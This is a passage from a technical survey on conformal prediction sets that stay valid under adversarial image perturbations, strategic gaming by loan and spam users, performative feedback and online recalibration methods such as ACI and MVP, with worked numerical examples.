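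On CIFAR-10, with a network trained on unaltered images, calibrating at an attack strength of 8/255 kept coverage between 88% and 92% for test attacks from 4/255 to 10/255. Calibrating at 16/255 kept coverage in the same range for test attacks from 13/255 to 18/255. But the sets were nearly useless, averaging about 8 and 8.6 labels out of ten.

Training the network on attacked images shrank the prediction sets but changed the pattern. The table shows coverage for a network calibrated at 8/255, and its set size under an 8/255 attack.

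| Attack strength in training | Coverage at 2/255 | Coverage at 8/255 | Coverage at 14/255 | Average set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.0% | 89.3% | 85.2% | 7.97 |
| 4/255 | 93.6% | 90.7% | 86.1% | 4.38 |
| 8/255 | 91.3% | 91.4% | 89.9% | 2.71 |
| 12/255 | 70.7% | 90.0% | 92.0% | 1.11 |
| 16/255 | 67.1% | 90.3% | 94.1% | 1.46 |

In the last two rows, a weaker attack lowers coverage more than the one used for calibration. The attack takes a single step and uses the true label to decide which way to move each pixel. A network trained on many such images can probably learn to predict the label from the pattern the attack leaves, and it loses that cue when a weaker attack makes the pattern faint. Coverage at 4/255 was also low for both networks, at 83% and 80%, so it would probably be lowest for users who alter nothing.

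Coverage stays at or above the target if the real attack never raises a true answer's score above the level the calibration attack would have produced on the same image. An attack that changes the pixels less can still raise the score more, so a smaller change is not enough for the guarantee. An operator who wants protection at several strengths can run the attack at each strength and calibrate on the highest score for each image, counting the unaltered version. The guarantee then holds for all the strengths tried, but it does not extend to other kinds of attack, such as a rotation, a sticker or a longer search within the same pixel limit. For those, the operator can only measure coverage by testing.

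### Covering most perturbations instead of all

Ghosh, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Probabilistically Robust Conformal Prediction*, relax the goal differently. They assume that the perturbation is random and independent of the image and its label, and they require 90% coverage over images and perturbations together.

Their method sets two levels whose product is the target. For 90%, the operator might aim to cover about 94.7% of perturbations on 95% of images, since 0.947 × 0.95 = 0.90. The steps are:

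1. Draw many random perturbations of each calibration image and compute the true label's score on each altered copy.
2. For each image, record the score that 94.7% of its copies stay at or below.
3. Set the threshold so that about 95% of the recorded scores are at or below it.

The recorded scores are estimates from finitely many copies, which adds some error. The method needs no special score and no extra runs on new inputs. It suits camera noise, compression and other accidental distortions that the operator can simulate.

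This guarantee does not cover a deliberate attacker, because the attacker's change depends on the image. Suppose that on every image, one perturbation in 10,000 removes the true label from the set. Coverage is then 99.99% under random perturbations but zero under an attacker who can find the harmful ones. Image classifiers can come close to this case, since they often tolerate random noise much larger than the adversarial changes that fool them. The one-sample smoothing method also averages over random noise, but its average does limit the attacker because the operator adds the noise after the attacker has chosen the image.

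### Choosing a defence as in a game

An operator may have several networks, each trained against a different attack, and not know which attack an attacker will use. *Game-Theoretic Defenses for Adversarially Robust Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Bao and colleagues, 2026) treats the choice as a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. The attacker picks an attack to make the prediction sets as large as possible, and the operator picks a network to keep them small.

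An earlier version, Luo, Bao and colleagues (2024), in *Game-Theoretic Defenses for Robust Conformal Prediction Against Adversarial Attacks in Medical Imaging*, gives the procedure. For each network, the operator computes a threshold under every listed attack and keeps the largest. The operator then measures the average set size for each pairing of network and attack on separate images. With two of each, and invented numbers, the result might be:

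| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Network A | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| Network B | 4.0 | 3.0 |

An operator who always uses network A risks sets averaging 5.0 labels, and one who always uses B risks 4.0. Suppose the operator uses A with probability p. The average set size is 2p + 4(1 − p) = 4 − 2p under attack 1 and 5p + 3(1 − p) = 3 + 2p under attack 2. Both equal 3.5 at p = 1/4, so an operator who uses A a quarter of the time can expect sets of 3.5 labels on average, whichever attack the attacker chooses. The attacker can keep the average at 3.5 by using each attack half the time, so neither side can guarantee a better average.

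The gain depends on the attacker not knowing which network is in use. An attacker who learns this before choosing an attack gets 5.0 labels a quarter of the time and 4.0 otherwise, an average of 4.25. The operator would then do better to use B every time.

Coverage doesn't depend on how the networks are mixed, because each network already has a threshold high enough for each listed attack. But the proof covers only an attacker who uses the same attack on every image. Suppose attack 1 removes the true label from the prediction set on one tenth of images, and attack 2 does so on a different tenth. Either attack alone leaves 90% coverage, but an attacker who picks the more damaging one for each image reduces it to 80%. Calibrating on each image's worst score across the attacks, as Carlevaro and colleagues do, protects against this attacker.

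In the medical experiments, mixing was often unnecessary because the best strategy was a single robust network. On abdominal CT scans with 11 possible labels, an ordinary network's sets averaged 8.9 labels under PGD, while three adversarially trained networks averaged 1.5 to 1.6 labels with at least 90% coverage. Most of the improvement therefore came from adversarial training. With a different score, coverage on unaltered scans fell as low as 79.5%, even though "no attack" was on the list. The theorem rules out a shortfall of that size, so the experiment probably computed calibration and test scores differently.

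Solving Luo and colleagues' game finds the best response to the listed attacks, but the guarantee doesn't cover any others. They compute the listed attacks on the undefended network, so an attack computed on the defended network is not covered, even if it uses a listed algorithm.

### Which method for which attacker

The set sizes below come from different networks and budgets, so they show what to expect from each method but don't rank them.

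| Method | Assumption about the attacker | Proof or measurement | Cost | Typical set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier at test time (Jeary and colleagues) | Any change within the budget | Proof | 0.2 to 7 seconds per input, small networks only | 4.5 of 10 labels, 22.5 of 100 |
| Verifier at calibration (Jeary and colleagues) | Any change within the budget | Proof | The same per calibration case, none in service | 5.0 of 10, 23.7 of 100 |
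| Network with limited rate of change (Massena and colleagues) | Any change within the budget | Proof | Training a special network, little in service | Smaller than earlier robust methods' in their tests |
| Worst of several listed attacks (Carlevaro and colleagues) | Uses only listed attacks and settings | Proof for the list, measurement beyond it | Every attack on every calibration case | 8.4 of 1,000 with a robust network, all 1,000 with a standard one |
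| One attack at one strength (Qian and Xing) | Raises no true answer's score further than the calibration attack | Proof under that condition, otherwise measurement | One attack per calibration case | 8.0 of 10 with ordinary training, 2.7 with training at the same strength |
| Random perturbations (Ghosh and colleagues) | None: the changes are accidental | Proof for the chosen noise, up to sampling error | Many noisy copies per calibration case | Smaller than early smoothing's on CIFAR-100 |
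| Game between networks and attacks (Luo and colleagues) | Uses one listed attack on all inputs | Proof for the list, measurement beyond it | Training several networks and testing every pairing | About 1.5 of 11 with robust networks |

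## Users who change their features to get a better decision

Most loan applicants want a loan and will change their application only if the better chance of approval is worth the effort. An operator who can describe that trade-off has fewer changes to guard against than one facing an attacker determined to break the model, and can often return smaller prediction sets.

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues gave this problem its standard form in *Strategic Classification* (2015). An operator publishes a rule that accepts or rejects people according to their features x. Each person knows the rule and can change x to x′ at a cost c(x, x′). The best response is the x′ that maximises

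(value of the decision at x′) − c(x, x′).

Leaving features unchanged takes no effort or expense, so users change them only when the benefit outweighs both. The operator chooses the decision rule before users respond, and therefore has to judge a rule by how it performs after everyone has responded.

### A cut-off for loans

Suppose applicants' credit ratings are spread evenly from 0 to 100. Those rated 60 or above will repay a loan, and the rest will default. A loan is worth 1 to each applicant and each extra rating point costs them 0.1, so nobody adds more than 10 points. Assume for now that adding points doesn't make anyone more likely to repay.

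| Published cut-off | Who adds points | Defaulters accepted | Repayers who must pay to get in | Repayers refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | Ratings 50–60 | 10% of applicants | None | None |
| 65 | Ratings 55–65 | 5% | 5% | None |
| 70 | Ratings 60–70 | None | 10% | None |
| 75 | Ratings 65–75 | None | 10% | 5% |

At a cut-off of 70 the lender makes no mistakes, but a tenth of all applicants now spend an average of half the loan's value to qualify, though they would all have repaid anyway. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) shows that, in general, more conservative cut-offs help the institution at the expense of the people it judges. The burden can also be uneven. If some applicants must pay twice as much per point, they can add only five points, so a cut-off of 70 rejects those among them rated 60 to 65 even though they would repay.

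The best cut-off is easy to find when there is only one feature, but with many features and arbitrary costs, even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. However, Hardt and colleagues found a natural class of cost functions for which an operator can get arbitrarily close to the best rule using only labelled examples and knowledge of the costs.

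### When the change is real

Some applicants raise their rating by paying off expensive debt, which may also make them safer borrowers. *PAC Learning with Improvements* (Attias, Blum and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes such improvement from gaming by the label used to judge a decision. The correct label is the one users had before the change if they are gaming the rule, and the one they have afterwards if they are improving.

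Real improvement makes the lender's problem easier. With a cut-off of 65, applicants rated 55 to 60 who reach it by gaming will default, but those who reach it by really improving will repay. If the improvement is real, any cut-off from 60 to 70 gives zero error, so the lender doesn't need to find one exact value. Repayers who have to climb from 60 to 65 might consider that effort an error, but Attias and colleagues don't count it as one.

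Improvement can also make a learned rule less accurate if the rule wrongly accepts a point that people can move to. In one example, half the population can move anywhere, and the true rule rejects a single point in the middle of the accepted range. A training sample is unlikely to contain that point. But if the learned rule accepts it, everyone who can move may go there, and the rule is then wrong about half the population. Coverage can fail in the same way if the prediction sets miss the true label in a region that has almost no weight in calibration, because a large share of the users who respond can move there.

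When people can either cheat or improve, the cut-off affects which they choose. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (Alhanouti and Naghizadeh, 2025) models cheating as easier and improvement as more likely to add many points to a person's rating. A cut-off just above someone's rating makes cheating attractive, while one further away may be reachable only by improving. In the model, a firm that anticipates these choices sets a stricter cut-off purely for its own benefit, and more people improve as a result. In simulations based on FICO credit-score statistics, a firm that equalised acceptance between groups without anticipating people's responses could leave disadvantaged groups with less reason to improve.

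### Prediction sets when users want one answer excluded

To see how gaming affects coverage, suppose an applicant with rating x repays with probability x%, and the model predicts this probability correctly. The score is again one minus the model's probability. With a large calibration set and α = 0.1, the ordinary threshold is 0.684. Prediction sets include "default" for ratings up to 68.4 and "repay" for ratings of 31.6 or more, and they contain 1.37 answers on average. The lender approves automatically when the set contains only "repay", which happens for ratings above 68.4.

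If applicants can still add up to 10 points, everyone rated above 58.4 can get automatic approval. Coverage falls only from 90% to 86%, but the share of automatically approved applicants who default rises from 16% to 21%.

Csillag and colleagues handle this by applying the worst-score calibration described earlier to a list 𝒟 of alterations that users might make. This method gives coverage of at least 1 − α under every listed alteration at once, averaged over calibration sets. They also prove a guarantee for the operator's own calibration set, assuming the cases are independent. With 1,000 cases, at least 95% of calibration sets give coverage of about 86% or more under every listed alteration.

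In the loan example, a defaulter who adds 10 points raises the score of the true answer by 0.10. A repayer who adds points lowers that score, so it is worst for a repayer when the rating is unaltered. An attacker who only wants the prediction sets to be wrong would also lower repayers' ratings. The table gives the average set size on unaltered inputs for a reach of 10 points and, for users who can easily change their rating, 30 points.

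| Users the lender guards against | Reach of 10 points | Reach of 30 points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.37 | 1.37 |
| Applicants who want approval, one threshold per label | 1.47 | 1.67 |
| Applicants who want approval, single threshold | 1.48 | 1.74 |
| Attackers who move ratings either way | 1.57 | 1.97 |

Changing features takes money or effort, so users can move only so far, and they move toward the decision they want. When they can move up to 30 points, prediction sets built to withstand any attacker include every label for almost all applicants. Sets with a separate threshold for each label still rule out a label for a third of applicants, because only the threshold for "default" has to be raised.

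If applicants can raise their ratings by up to 10 points, separate thresholds move the automatic approval line up to 78.4. The lender then approves exactly the people it would have approved if nobody had gamed the system. As with the simple cut-off, though, people whose original ratings are between 68.4 and 78.4 now have to game the system to be approved.

These savings disappear if the lender is wrong about users' motives or costs. A rival might want other people's applications refused, and a broker with software that rewrites thousands of applications may pay almost nothing for each change.

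### Building the list of alterations

Csillag and colleagues suggest three ways to build 𝒟:

- **Best responses at several cost levels.** The operator writes down what users gain and what changes cost, then computes the best response with the cost divided by λ, for several values of λ from 0 to 1. At λ = 1 users respond fully, and near 0 they change nothing. In the loan example, λ = 0.5 doubles the cost and halves the reach to 5 points.
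- **A simulator.** The operator runs a program that imitates users, feeds its output back in, and repeats this up to a maximum number of rounds. The program could be a language model prompted to act as a particular kind of applicant.
- **Random search.** A simulated user tries a few small random changes, keeps the one with the highest gain, and repeats.

For prediction sets, the user's gain is defined as the score of the answer the user wants excluded. A spammer, for instance, looks for wording that lowers the model's probability of spam.

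The experiments used nine data sets with simulated users. The table covers five of these data sets, with simulated users who weigh the gain from changing their features against the effort. "Retrained" refers to a model trained in ten rounds on data that simulated users had altered in response to the previous round's model.

| Data | Ordinary coverage | Robust coverage | Extra answers per set | Ordinary coverage, retrained | Extra answers, retrained |
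|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student dropout | 57% | 90% | 1.08 | 76% | 0.52 |
| Spam | 15% | 91% | 1.06 | 40% | 0.38 |
| Online shopping | 44% | 89% | 0.14 | 64% | 0.08 |
| Credit default, Taiwan | 77% | 90% | 0.46 | 75% | 0.39 |
| Income above $50,000 | 37% | 89% | 1.65 | 60% | 0.99 |

The theorem predicts the robust sets' coverage of about 90%, since the simulated users made the listed changes. The increase in set size is more informative. It was small for online shopping, but the income task has only two possible answers, so an increase of 1.65 leaves the sets close to trivial. Retraining made the increase smaller in all five tasks, because the retrained model is harder for users to manipulate.

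The fall to 15% coverage on the spam data probably overstates what spammers could do. About 60% of the messages are legitimate, and wording that lowers the probability of spam can only help keep "not spam" in their prediction sets. Spammers who only tried to lower that probability could therefore not have pushed coverage much below 50%. Some of the simulated changes must have made legitimate messages look like spam, which no sender would want.

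### The price of a wrong list

Users may put more effort into changing their features than the operator expected. Csillag and colleagues calibrated on random search with a set number of rounds. The guarantee held for users who searched for fewer rounds, but users who searched for more could break it, unless the operator had calibrated on enough rounds that further search changed little.

For other errors, the total variation penalty described earlier can make the guarantee useless even when the list is only slightly wrong. Suppose the lender lists "add exactly 10 points" and users add exactly 10.1. For an applicant rated 50, the event "the new rating is 60.1" has probability 1 in reality and 0 in the lender's model. The distance is therefore 1, the largest possible, and coverage is guaranteed only to be at least 90% − 100% = −10%, which is always true. The actual loss of coverage would be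 negligible, but total variation distance doesn't account for how close 60 and 60.1 are.

If the lender models the increase as normally distributed around 10 points with a standard deviation of 2, and users' actual increases are normally distributed around 10.1 with the same standard deviation, the distance is only 0.02 and the guarantee is 88%. If users' average increase is 11 points, the guarantee drops to 70%. Listing random alterations therefore helps only if the users' own changes also vary. If all users add exactly 10.1 points, the distance from the normal curve is still 1.

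If adding points always moves the score in the same direction, the lender can take the simpler option of listing increases of up to 12 points, which covers an increase of 10.1 without any penalty. When Csillag and colleagues ran tests with extra noise in users' behaviour, coverage stayed roughly intact under small errors in the list but failed under large ones. The retrained model, which had allowed smaller sets, was more sensitive to these errors than the ordinary model.

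### A moving threshold and a changing outcome

Applicants who know the approval line aim for it, so recalibrating on a list of responses to the current threshold is not enough. Suppose the lender simulates users who stop just past the current line, at a rating of 68.5. Their worst scores are 0.685, so recalibration moves the threshold from 0.684 to 0.685. This small change restores 90% coverage on the simulated data. But real users then stop just past the new line, and coverage falls to 86% again.

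Listing each user's response to every possible threshold, as described earlier, prevents this. In this example, the list includes every increase up to 10 points, and the table of set sizes was computed this way. This is easy with one feature, but with many features the operator has to solve a separate optimisation problem for each user and threshold, or approximate the answers with a search.

The guarantee also assumes that the true outcome stays fixed. Real improvement often breaks this assumption without harming coverage. If a defaulter rated 60 pays off debt, reaches 70 and now repays, the true outcome's score at the new rating is 0.30, well below the threshold, so the prediction set still includes it.

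The danger is a change that improves the rating but worsens the outcome. Suppose an applicant has a rating of 75 and would have repaid, but then opens several credit cards. This lowers the share of available credit in use and raises the rating to 85, but the applicant overspends and defaults. The true answer is now "default", and its score of 0.85 is above the single robust threshold of 0.738, so the prediction set leaves it out. Calibration would have recorded this applicant's worst score as 0.25, because it considered only "repay".

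An operator could give each case the worst score among all the input-outcome pairs it might become. The rank argument would still hold, but the operator would need to know how each change to the input affects the outcome. Allowing every outcome for every case would avoid this requirement, but at least 90% of prediction sets would then contain every answer.

### When the system retrains on what users do

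If the operator can wait for users to respond and then observe the outcomes, those outcomes already include the effects of the users' changes. Performative prediction is the study of models whose deployment changes the data they later receive. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that strategic classification is a special case. A model is stable, or at equilibrium, if it is the best model for the data its deployment produces, so that retraining would leave it unchanged.

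Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, ask when an operator can promise coverage at that point. Write D(f) for the distribution of cases that results from deploying model f. Their sensitivity L is a number for which

total variation distance between D(f) and D(g) ≤ L × (distance between f and g)

for every pair of models f and g. Equilibrium coverage is coverage on D(f*), where f* is a stable model.

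In the lending example, ratings run from 0 to 1 and receiving a loan changes the probability of repayment by λ. Moving the cut-off affects only applicants between the old and new positions, so L is λ times the highest density of applicants. If λ is 0.3, or 30 percentage points, L is 0.3 when ratings are spread evenly and 0.9 when applicants cluster so that the density reaches 3.

The value of L depends on how the operator measures distance between models. If ratings ran from 0 to 100, the same lender's L would be 0.009. The limit of 1 in the results suits models measured by the probability they output, and it isn't comparable with an L computed on another scale.

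Sharp cut-offs can also make it impossible to find a finite L. In the first loan example, a cut-off of 70 leaves 10% of applicants at a rating of exactly 70, and a cut-off of 70.01 leaves them at exactly 70.01. The two distributions are at least 0.1 apart, however little the cut-off moves. Mahrous and Di Pietro derive L from how quickly users' best responses change with the rule, but that doesn't work here. L can be finite if users aim less precisely.

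### Two environments that look alike

Mahrous and Di Pietro prove that if L is 1 or more, no procedure with a limited number of cases can promise both equilibrium coverage and informative sets in every environment. The proof uses two environments with one possible input and two outcomes, 0 and 1. The model reports θ, its probability of outcome 1, and the report influences what happens:

- In environment A, the true probability of outcome 1 is θ + ε, up to a maximum of 1 − ε.
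- In environment B, it is θ − ε, down to a minimum of ε.

Both have L = 1, because raising θ by some amount raises the true probability by at most that amount. With ε = 0.01 and a starting θ of 0.5, outcome 1 occurs 51% of the time in A and 49% in B. Retraining sets θ to the observed frequency, so θ gradually rises in A and falls in B. At equilibrium, outcome 1 has a probability of 99% in A and 1% in B, so the only informative set with 90% coverage is {1} in A and {0} in B.

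To choose between them, the operator has to know whether it is in environment A or B. But the probability of a 1 differs by at most 2ε between the two at any θ, so trying different values of θ doesn't help. For an operator with n cases, the proof picks ε in proportion to 1/n. With 1,000 cases and ε = 0.0005, the expected number of 1s differs by at most one, and chance variation usually hides that difference.

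"Impossible" here means that no single procedure works in every environment with that L. The difficult pair changes with n. For the fixed pair with ε = 0.01, an operator who knew it faced one of the two environments could tell which about 98% of the time from 10,000 cases at θ = 0.5. A lender with L = 1.2 may well face an environment where informative sets are achievable, but L alone can't guarantee it.

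The theorem must also require coverage for the set the operator actually returns, not just on average over the operator's own random choices. Otherwise, the all-or-nothing rule described earlier would satisfy both conditions.

The result also doesn't rule out coverage for the current population. An operator can get the ordinary guarantee at any L by freezing the model, letting users adapt and then calibrating on fresh cases, as long as users don't also respond to the new threshold. That guarantee doesn't show where repeated retraining will lead.

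### What feedback costs in data

When L is below 1, the promise is possible but needs more data. Suppose two environments differ by a small amount δ at any fixed model. Retraining passes on a fraction L of that difference, then a fraction L of the result, and so on. At equilibrium the difference has grown to

δ + Lδ + L²δ + … = δ/(1 − L).

The operator therefore has to estimate the environment 1/(1 − L) times more precisely than it would without feedback. Precision improves only with the square root of the number of cases, so the operator needs about 1/(1 − L)² times as much data. That factor is 4 at L = 0.5, about 11 at L = 0.7 and 100 at L = 0.9. No method that keeps its sets informative can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors. A method by Mahrous and Di Pietro achieves it under favourable conditions on the training problem, while their more general method needs a factor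 of up to 1/(1 − L)³.

In a simulation, a fitted line put the number of cases needed to bring coverage within two percentage points of the target at about 107/(1 − L)² + 97. That is roughly 200 cases without feedback (L = 0) and 1,290 at L = 0.7. The increase is about sixfold, less than the predicted 11-fold, because the 97 cases do not depend on L.

The operator retrains for several rounds, averages the later models, deploys the average and calibrates on cases collected after deployment. If the deployed model is within a distance e of the stable one, equilibrium coverage is at least 1 − α − Le. Any method that brings the deployed model closer to the stable one therefore also improves the coverage guarantee.

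Mahrous and Di Pietro tested this on a public credit-scoring data set with simulated manipulation. As they strengthened the manipulation, intervals calibrated on the old, unmanipulated data fell well below 90% coverage. Their method stayed close to 90% by using much wider intervals. They did not compare it with an ordinary model recalibrated once on fresh data, so the experiment can't show how much of the benefit came from seeking equilibrium.

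This approach can give smaller prediction sets than calibration on a list of alterations, because it covers only the response that occurs rather than every response that might. It suits systems that stabilize and receive outcome data quickly. A lender may wait years to learn which borrowers default, and never learns whether the applicants it refused would have defaulted, so it may have to rely on a list.

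### Randomising the rule

An operator can also make gaming less attractive. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (Geary and Gouk, 2025) studies an operator who publishes several rules and the probability of using each, then draws one at random for each applicant.

Suppose a lender has two equally good rules, one based on bank statements and the other on employment records. Gaming either rule costs an applicant 0.7, and the loan is worth 1. If the lender always uses the same rule, an applicant gains 0.3 by gaming it. If the lender picks between them with equal probability, gaming one costs 0.7 for a half chance of a loan, and gaming both costs 1.4 for a certain loan. Both options cost more than they return on average, so applicants leave their records alone. If gaming cost only 0.4 per rule, applicants would game both, and randomising would only double their cost.

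The best randomised rule is always at least as accurate as the best fixed one, because an operator can put all the probability on one rule. Geary and Gouk also show that it is strictly better when the best fixed rule still makes errors and two equally good rules exist that users can't game with the same change. Their proof assumes that users' best responses cause the most errors. That fits defaulters, but in the first loan example with a cut-off of 70, repayers also had to add points to get a loan, and discouraging them would have made the lender less accurate. The result is therefore more convincing where most people gaming a rule are unqualified.

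Geary and Gouk find that learning a randomised rule takes about as much data as learning a fixed one. But under a randomised rule, two identical applicants can get different decisions, and they note that regulation may limit this. Applicants could also keep resubmitting until they draw the rule they prepared for, so an operator has to prevent that.

### Revealing only part of the rule

Hiding a decision rule completely sometimes makes an operator less accurate than publishing it, according to a 2021 result by Ghalme and colleagues cited in *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024). When the rule is hidden, qualified people may not know what they need to do to pass.

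Cohen and colleagues study truthful statements that leave some doubt about the decision rule. In one example, people's features are spread evenly from 0 to 2, and those at 1.9 or above are qualified. Acceptance is worth 1, and the cost of moving equals the distance moved. If the rule is fully published, the best cut-off is 2. Everyone from 1 upwards moves to 2, including the unqualified people between 1 and 1.9, and accuracy is 55%.

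Now suppose the operator keeps the cut-off at 2 but says only that it is either 1.8 or 2, and people believe 1.8 is 90% likely. Those between 0.9 and 1.8 move to 1.8, because the remaining 10% chance isn't worth another 0.2. Those between 1.8 and 1.9 stay put for the same reason. Only people at 1.9 or above reach 2, so accuracy is 100%.

This works because people are mostly wrong about the rule. In the example, 45% of them change their features to reach 1.8, at an average cost of 0.45, and gain nothing. Once they share their results with each other, their beliefs will change and the advantage will disappear. Choosing what to reveal is also NP-hard when beliefs can take any form, although Cohen and colleagues give efficient solutions for people who consider every cut-off in a range equally likely.

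For an operator who has to guarantee coverage, randomisation and partial disclosure are useful mainly for reducing how much users change their features. They justify calibrating against fewer possible changes, which gives smaller prediction sets, only if users respond as modelled. With worst-score calibration over every change users could feasibly make, the coverage guarantee holds even if users learn the rule.

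## Recalibrating while users attack

If true outcomes arrive soon after each prediction, an operator can adjust the threshold as misses occur instead of guessing beforehand how users will respond. This suits a spam filter, whose mistakes are discovered within hours, better than a lender who waits years for defaults. Retraining to an equilibrium also uses feedback, but it guarantees coverage only once users' behaviour has settled. Adjusting after every round gives a guarantee that holds for any sequence of cases, even one a user designs to defeat it.

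### Raising and lowering the error level

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, replace the fixed error rate α with a working error level αₜ that changes after every round t. The operator computes each threshold from the calibration scores as usual, but with αₜ in place of α. Let errₜ be 1 if the prediction set misses the truth in round t and 0 if it doesn't. The update is

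αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ),

where γ is the step size. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, a miss lowers the working level by 0.009, which enlarges the next sets, and a hit raises it by 0.001. One miss therefore balances nine hits. If αₜ drops below 0, the set contains every answer, and if it rises above 1, the set is empty.

The method, adaptive conformal inference (ACI), has a long-run guarantee with a short proof. A set with every answer can't miss, so αₜ rises again as soon as it is below 0. An empty set always misses, so αₜ falls again as soon as it is above 1. Each step is smaller than γ, so αₜ always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Adding up the updates over T rounds gives

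α_{T+1} = α₁ + γ(αT − number of misses),

and rearranging gives

(number of misses)/T − α = (α₁ − α_{T+1})/(γT).

The absolute value of the right-hand side is at most (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ)/(γT). With γ = 0.01 and α₁ = 0.1, this bound is 91/T, or about 0.09 after 1,000 rounds and 0.009 after 10,000.

This proof doesn't use probability, so it holds even if an adaptive adversary sees each prediction set before choosing the next case, and even if the calibration scores have been manipulated. Most of the 0.09 allows for too few misses, which doesn't lower coverage. Since the working level can't fall below −0.01, the number of misses can exceed a tenth of the rounds by at most 0.11/0.01, or 11. After 1,000 rounds, coverage is between 88.9% and 99.1%.

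ACI works well when the data change but don't react to the threshold. Gibbs and Candès used it to predict the volatility of 12 stocks. For some stocks, such as the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, a method with a fixed α had coverage far from 90% over two-year windows. ACI's coverage differed from 90% by about as much as random variation alone would produce.

### What a user can do within the bound

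Angelopoulos and colleagues note that long-run coverage is generally the best one can hope for on arbitrary sequences. It is still a weak guarantee. Bastani, Gupta and colleagues (2022) point out in *Practical Adversarial Multivalid Conformal Prediction* that an operator can meet a 90% target by returning every possible answer in nine rounds out of ten and an empty set in the tenth. This is the all-or-nothing rule from earlier, run on a schedule, and it satisfies the guarantee on every sequence.

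ACI can do something similar. Bastani and colleagues tested it on stock data sorted by score, an order in which ordinary split conformal prediction would have had zero coverage. ACI met its coverage target by returning the widest possible interval on most days.

A user can also choose when the misses happen. Suppose one user supplies every case and begins with 400 easy ones, whose true answers stay in the sets even as the sets shrink. The working level climbs from 0.1 to 0.5, where the threshold is the median calibration score. The user then switches to cases whose true answers score above every calibration score. The next 56 sets all miss, because each miss lowers the level by only 0.009 and the level must fall below 0 before the sets cover these answers. Coverage over all 456 rounds is still 88%.

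The bound limits the number of misses but counts every round equally. If a payment system screens 10,000 transactions, the thousand or so misses the bound permits could be the thousand largest payments. A bigger step shortens each run of misses, but they can still fall on the largest payments. With γ = 0.05, the user gets only 12 misses in a row, after preparing with just 80 easy cases.

When many people share a system, one user can affect everyone else's coverage. If half the traffic comes from a user whose easy cases are always covered, ACI still brings the overall miss rate to 10%, so the miss rate for everyone else rises to 20%. A user can also make the sets useless. If a fifth of all cases have true answers that score above every calibration score, ACI can cover those cases only by returning every possible answer. It has to do that about half the time to bring the overall miss rate down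 to 10%.

### Why a tight bound makes coverage fluctuate

The guarantee has a downside for honest users too, because the chance of coverage in any one round never settles at 90%. If every set had a 90% chance of containing the truth, the number of misses in a million rounds would vary by chance, with a standard deviation of 300. ACI with γ = 0.01 keeps that number at most 11 above 100,000 and at most 91 below it, so it has to enlarge the sets after bad luck and shrink them after good luck.

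Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, worked out how much of this is unavoidable. If the operator lets the gap between actual and target coverage shrink no faster than 1/√T, coverage on honest data can track the target as closely as ordinary split conformal prediction does, up to a constant factor. No method can achieve this at a faster rate. Their method returns ordinary split conformal sets and overrides them only when the number of misses is about to leave the permitted range. However, a gap of 1/√T lets an attacker cause up to 1,000 extra misses in a million rounds, compared with 11 under ACI.

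Shrinking the steps over time also steadies the sets, and *Online conformal prediction with decaying step sizes* (2024) proves that long-run coverage still holds for arbitrary sequences. But with small steps, the threshold responds slowly to an attack that starts late. Suppose the operator adds (errₜ − α)/√t to the threshold itself after each round, and a user keeps submitting a question whose true answer scores 0.90. If the threshold is at 0.80 when the attack starts, the user gets 12 misses in a row around round 10,000 and 112 around round 1,000,000.

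### Separate tallies for groups and thresholds

*Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) also stresses that long-run coverage doesn't ensure reliable coverage at any particular time. Bastani and colleagues reduce the problem by requiring 90% coverage within each of many groups of rounds. Their method, MVP, divides the possible thresholds into narrow bands and counts hits and misses for every combination of group and band. The groups can overlap, and the operator names them in advance, as with group-wise calibration on a fixed calibration set.

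When a case arrives, MVP combines the tallies for all the groups the case belongs to and looks for two neighbouring bands, one with too many misses and one with too few. It then picks at random between two thresholds, one just on each side of the border between those bands. The thresholds are almost equal, so nearly every case is either a hit under both or a miss under both. Either result improves one band's tally and worsens the other's, and MVP sets the odds so that these effects roughly cancel on average. If every band has missed too often, MVP uses the highest threshold, and if every band has missed too rarely, it uses the lowest.

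This rules out the schedule of full and empty sets, because coverage in the rounds with empty sets would be 0% instead of 90%. It also makes the burst of misses harder to repeat. When a user attacks while the sets are narrow, the misses count against the narrow bands, and hits from earlier rounds with wider sets can't offset them. If honest customers form a group, easy cases from outsiders can't offset misses among those customers either.

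The guarantee holds on average over MVP's random choices, against an adaptive adversary whose scores aren't concentrated on single values. The operator can enforce that condition by adding a little noise to the scores. In a test on stock returns with 20 overlapping groups of trading days, MVP kept its coverage on target in each group and ACI did not. On the sorted data where ACI had produced its widest intervals, MVP's thresholds rose with the scores.

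*The Relationship between No-Regret Learning and Online Conformal Prediction* (Ramalingam, Kiyani and Roth, 2025) extends ACI to groups more simply. Each group has one adjustable number, and the threshold for a case is the sum of the numbers for its groups. After each round, the method changes only the numbers for that case's groups. The count of misses in any group differs from its target by at most a multiple of √T. In the paper's experiments, this method reached the target faster than MVP. However, it doesn't keep separate tallies for different thresholds, so hits from wide sets can still offset misses from narrow ones.

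Smaller groups leave a user less room for manipulation, but their coverage takes longer to approach the target. In MVP, the coverage error for a combination that has occurred n times shrinks roughly as 1/√n, so a rarely used combination has little protection. Making every account its own group also lets a user reset the calibration by opening a new account. If each account's ACI level starts at 0.1, the user can cause 12 misses in a row, abandon the account and do the same with another. Coverage for that user stays at zero, so the operator has to limit new accounts or start them with wider sets.

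### Labels that appear only after a hit

All these methods require feedback on whether each set contained the true answer, and some require the true answer itself. In many systems, the operator learns the true answer only if the set contained it. For example, a shopping assistant might show several products, and the buyer either clicks on the right one or leaves. ACI with fixed calibration scores still works here, because its update uses only whether the set missed. But after a miss, the operator can't tell how much larger the set should have been.

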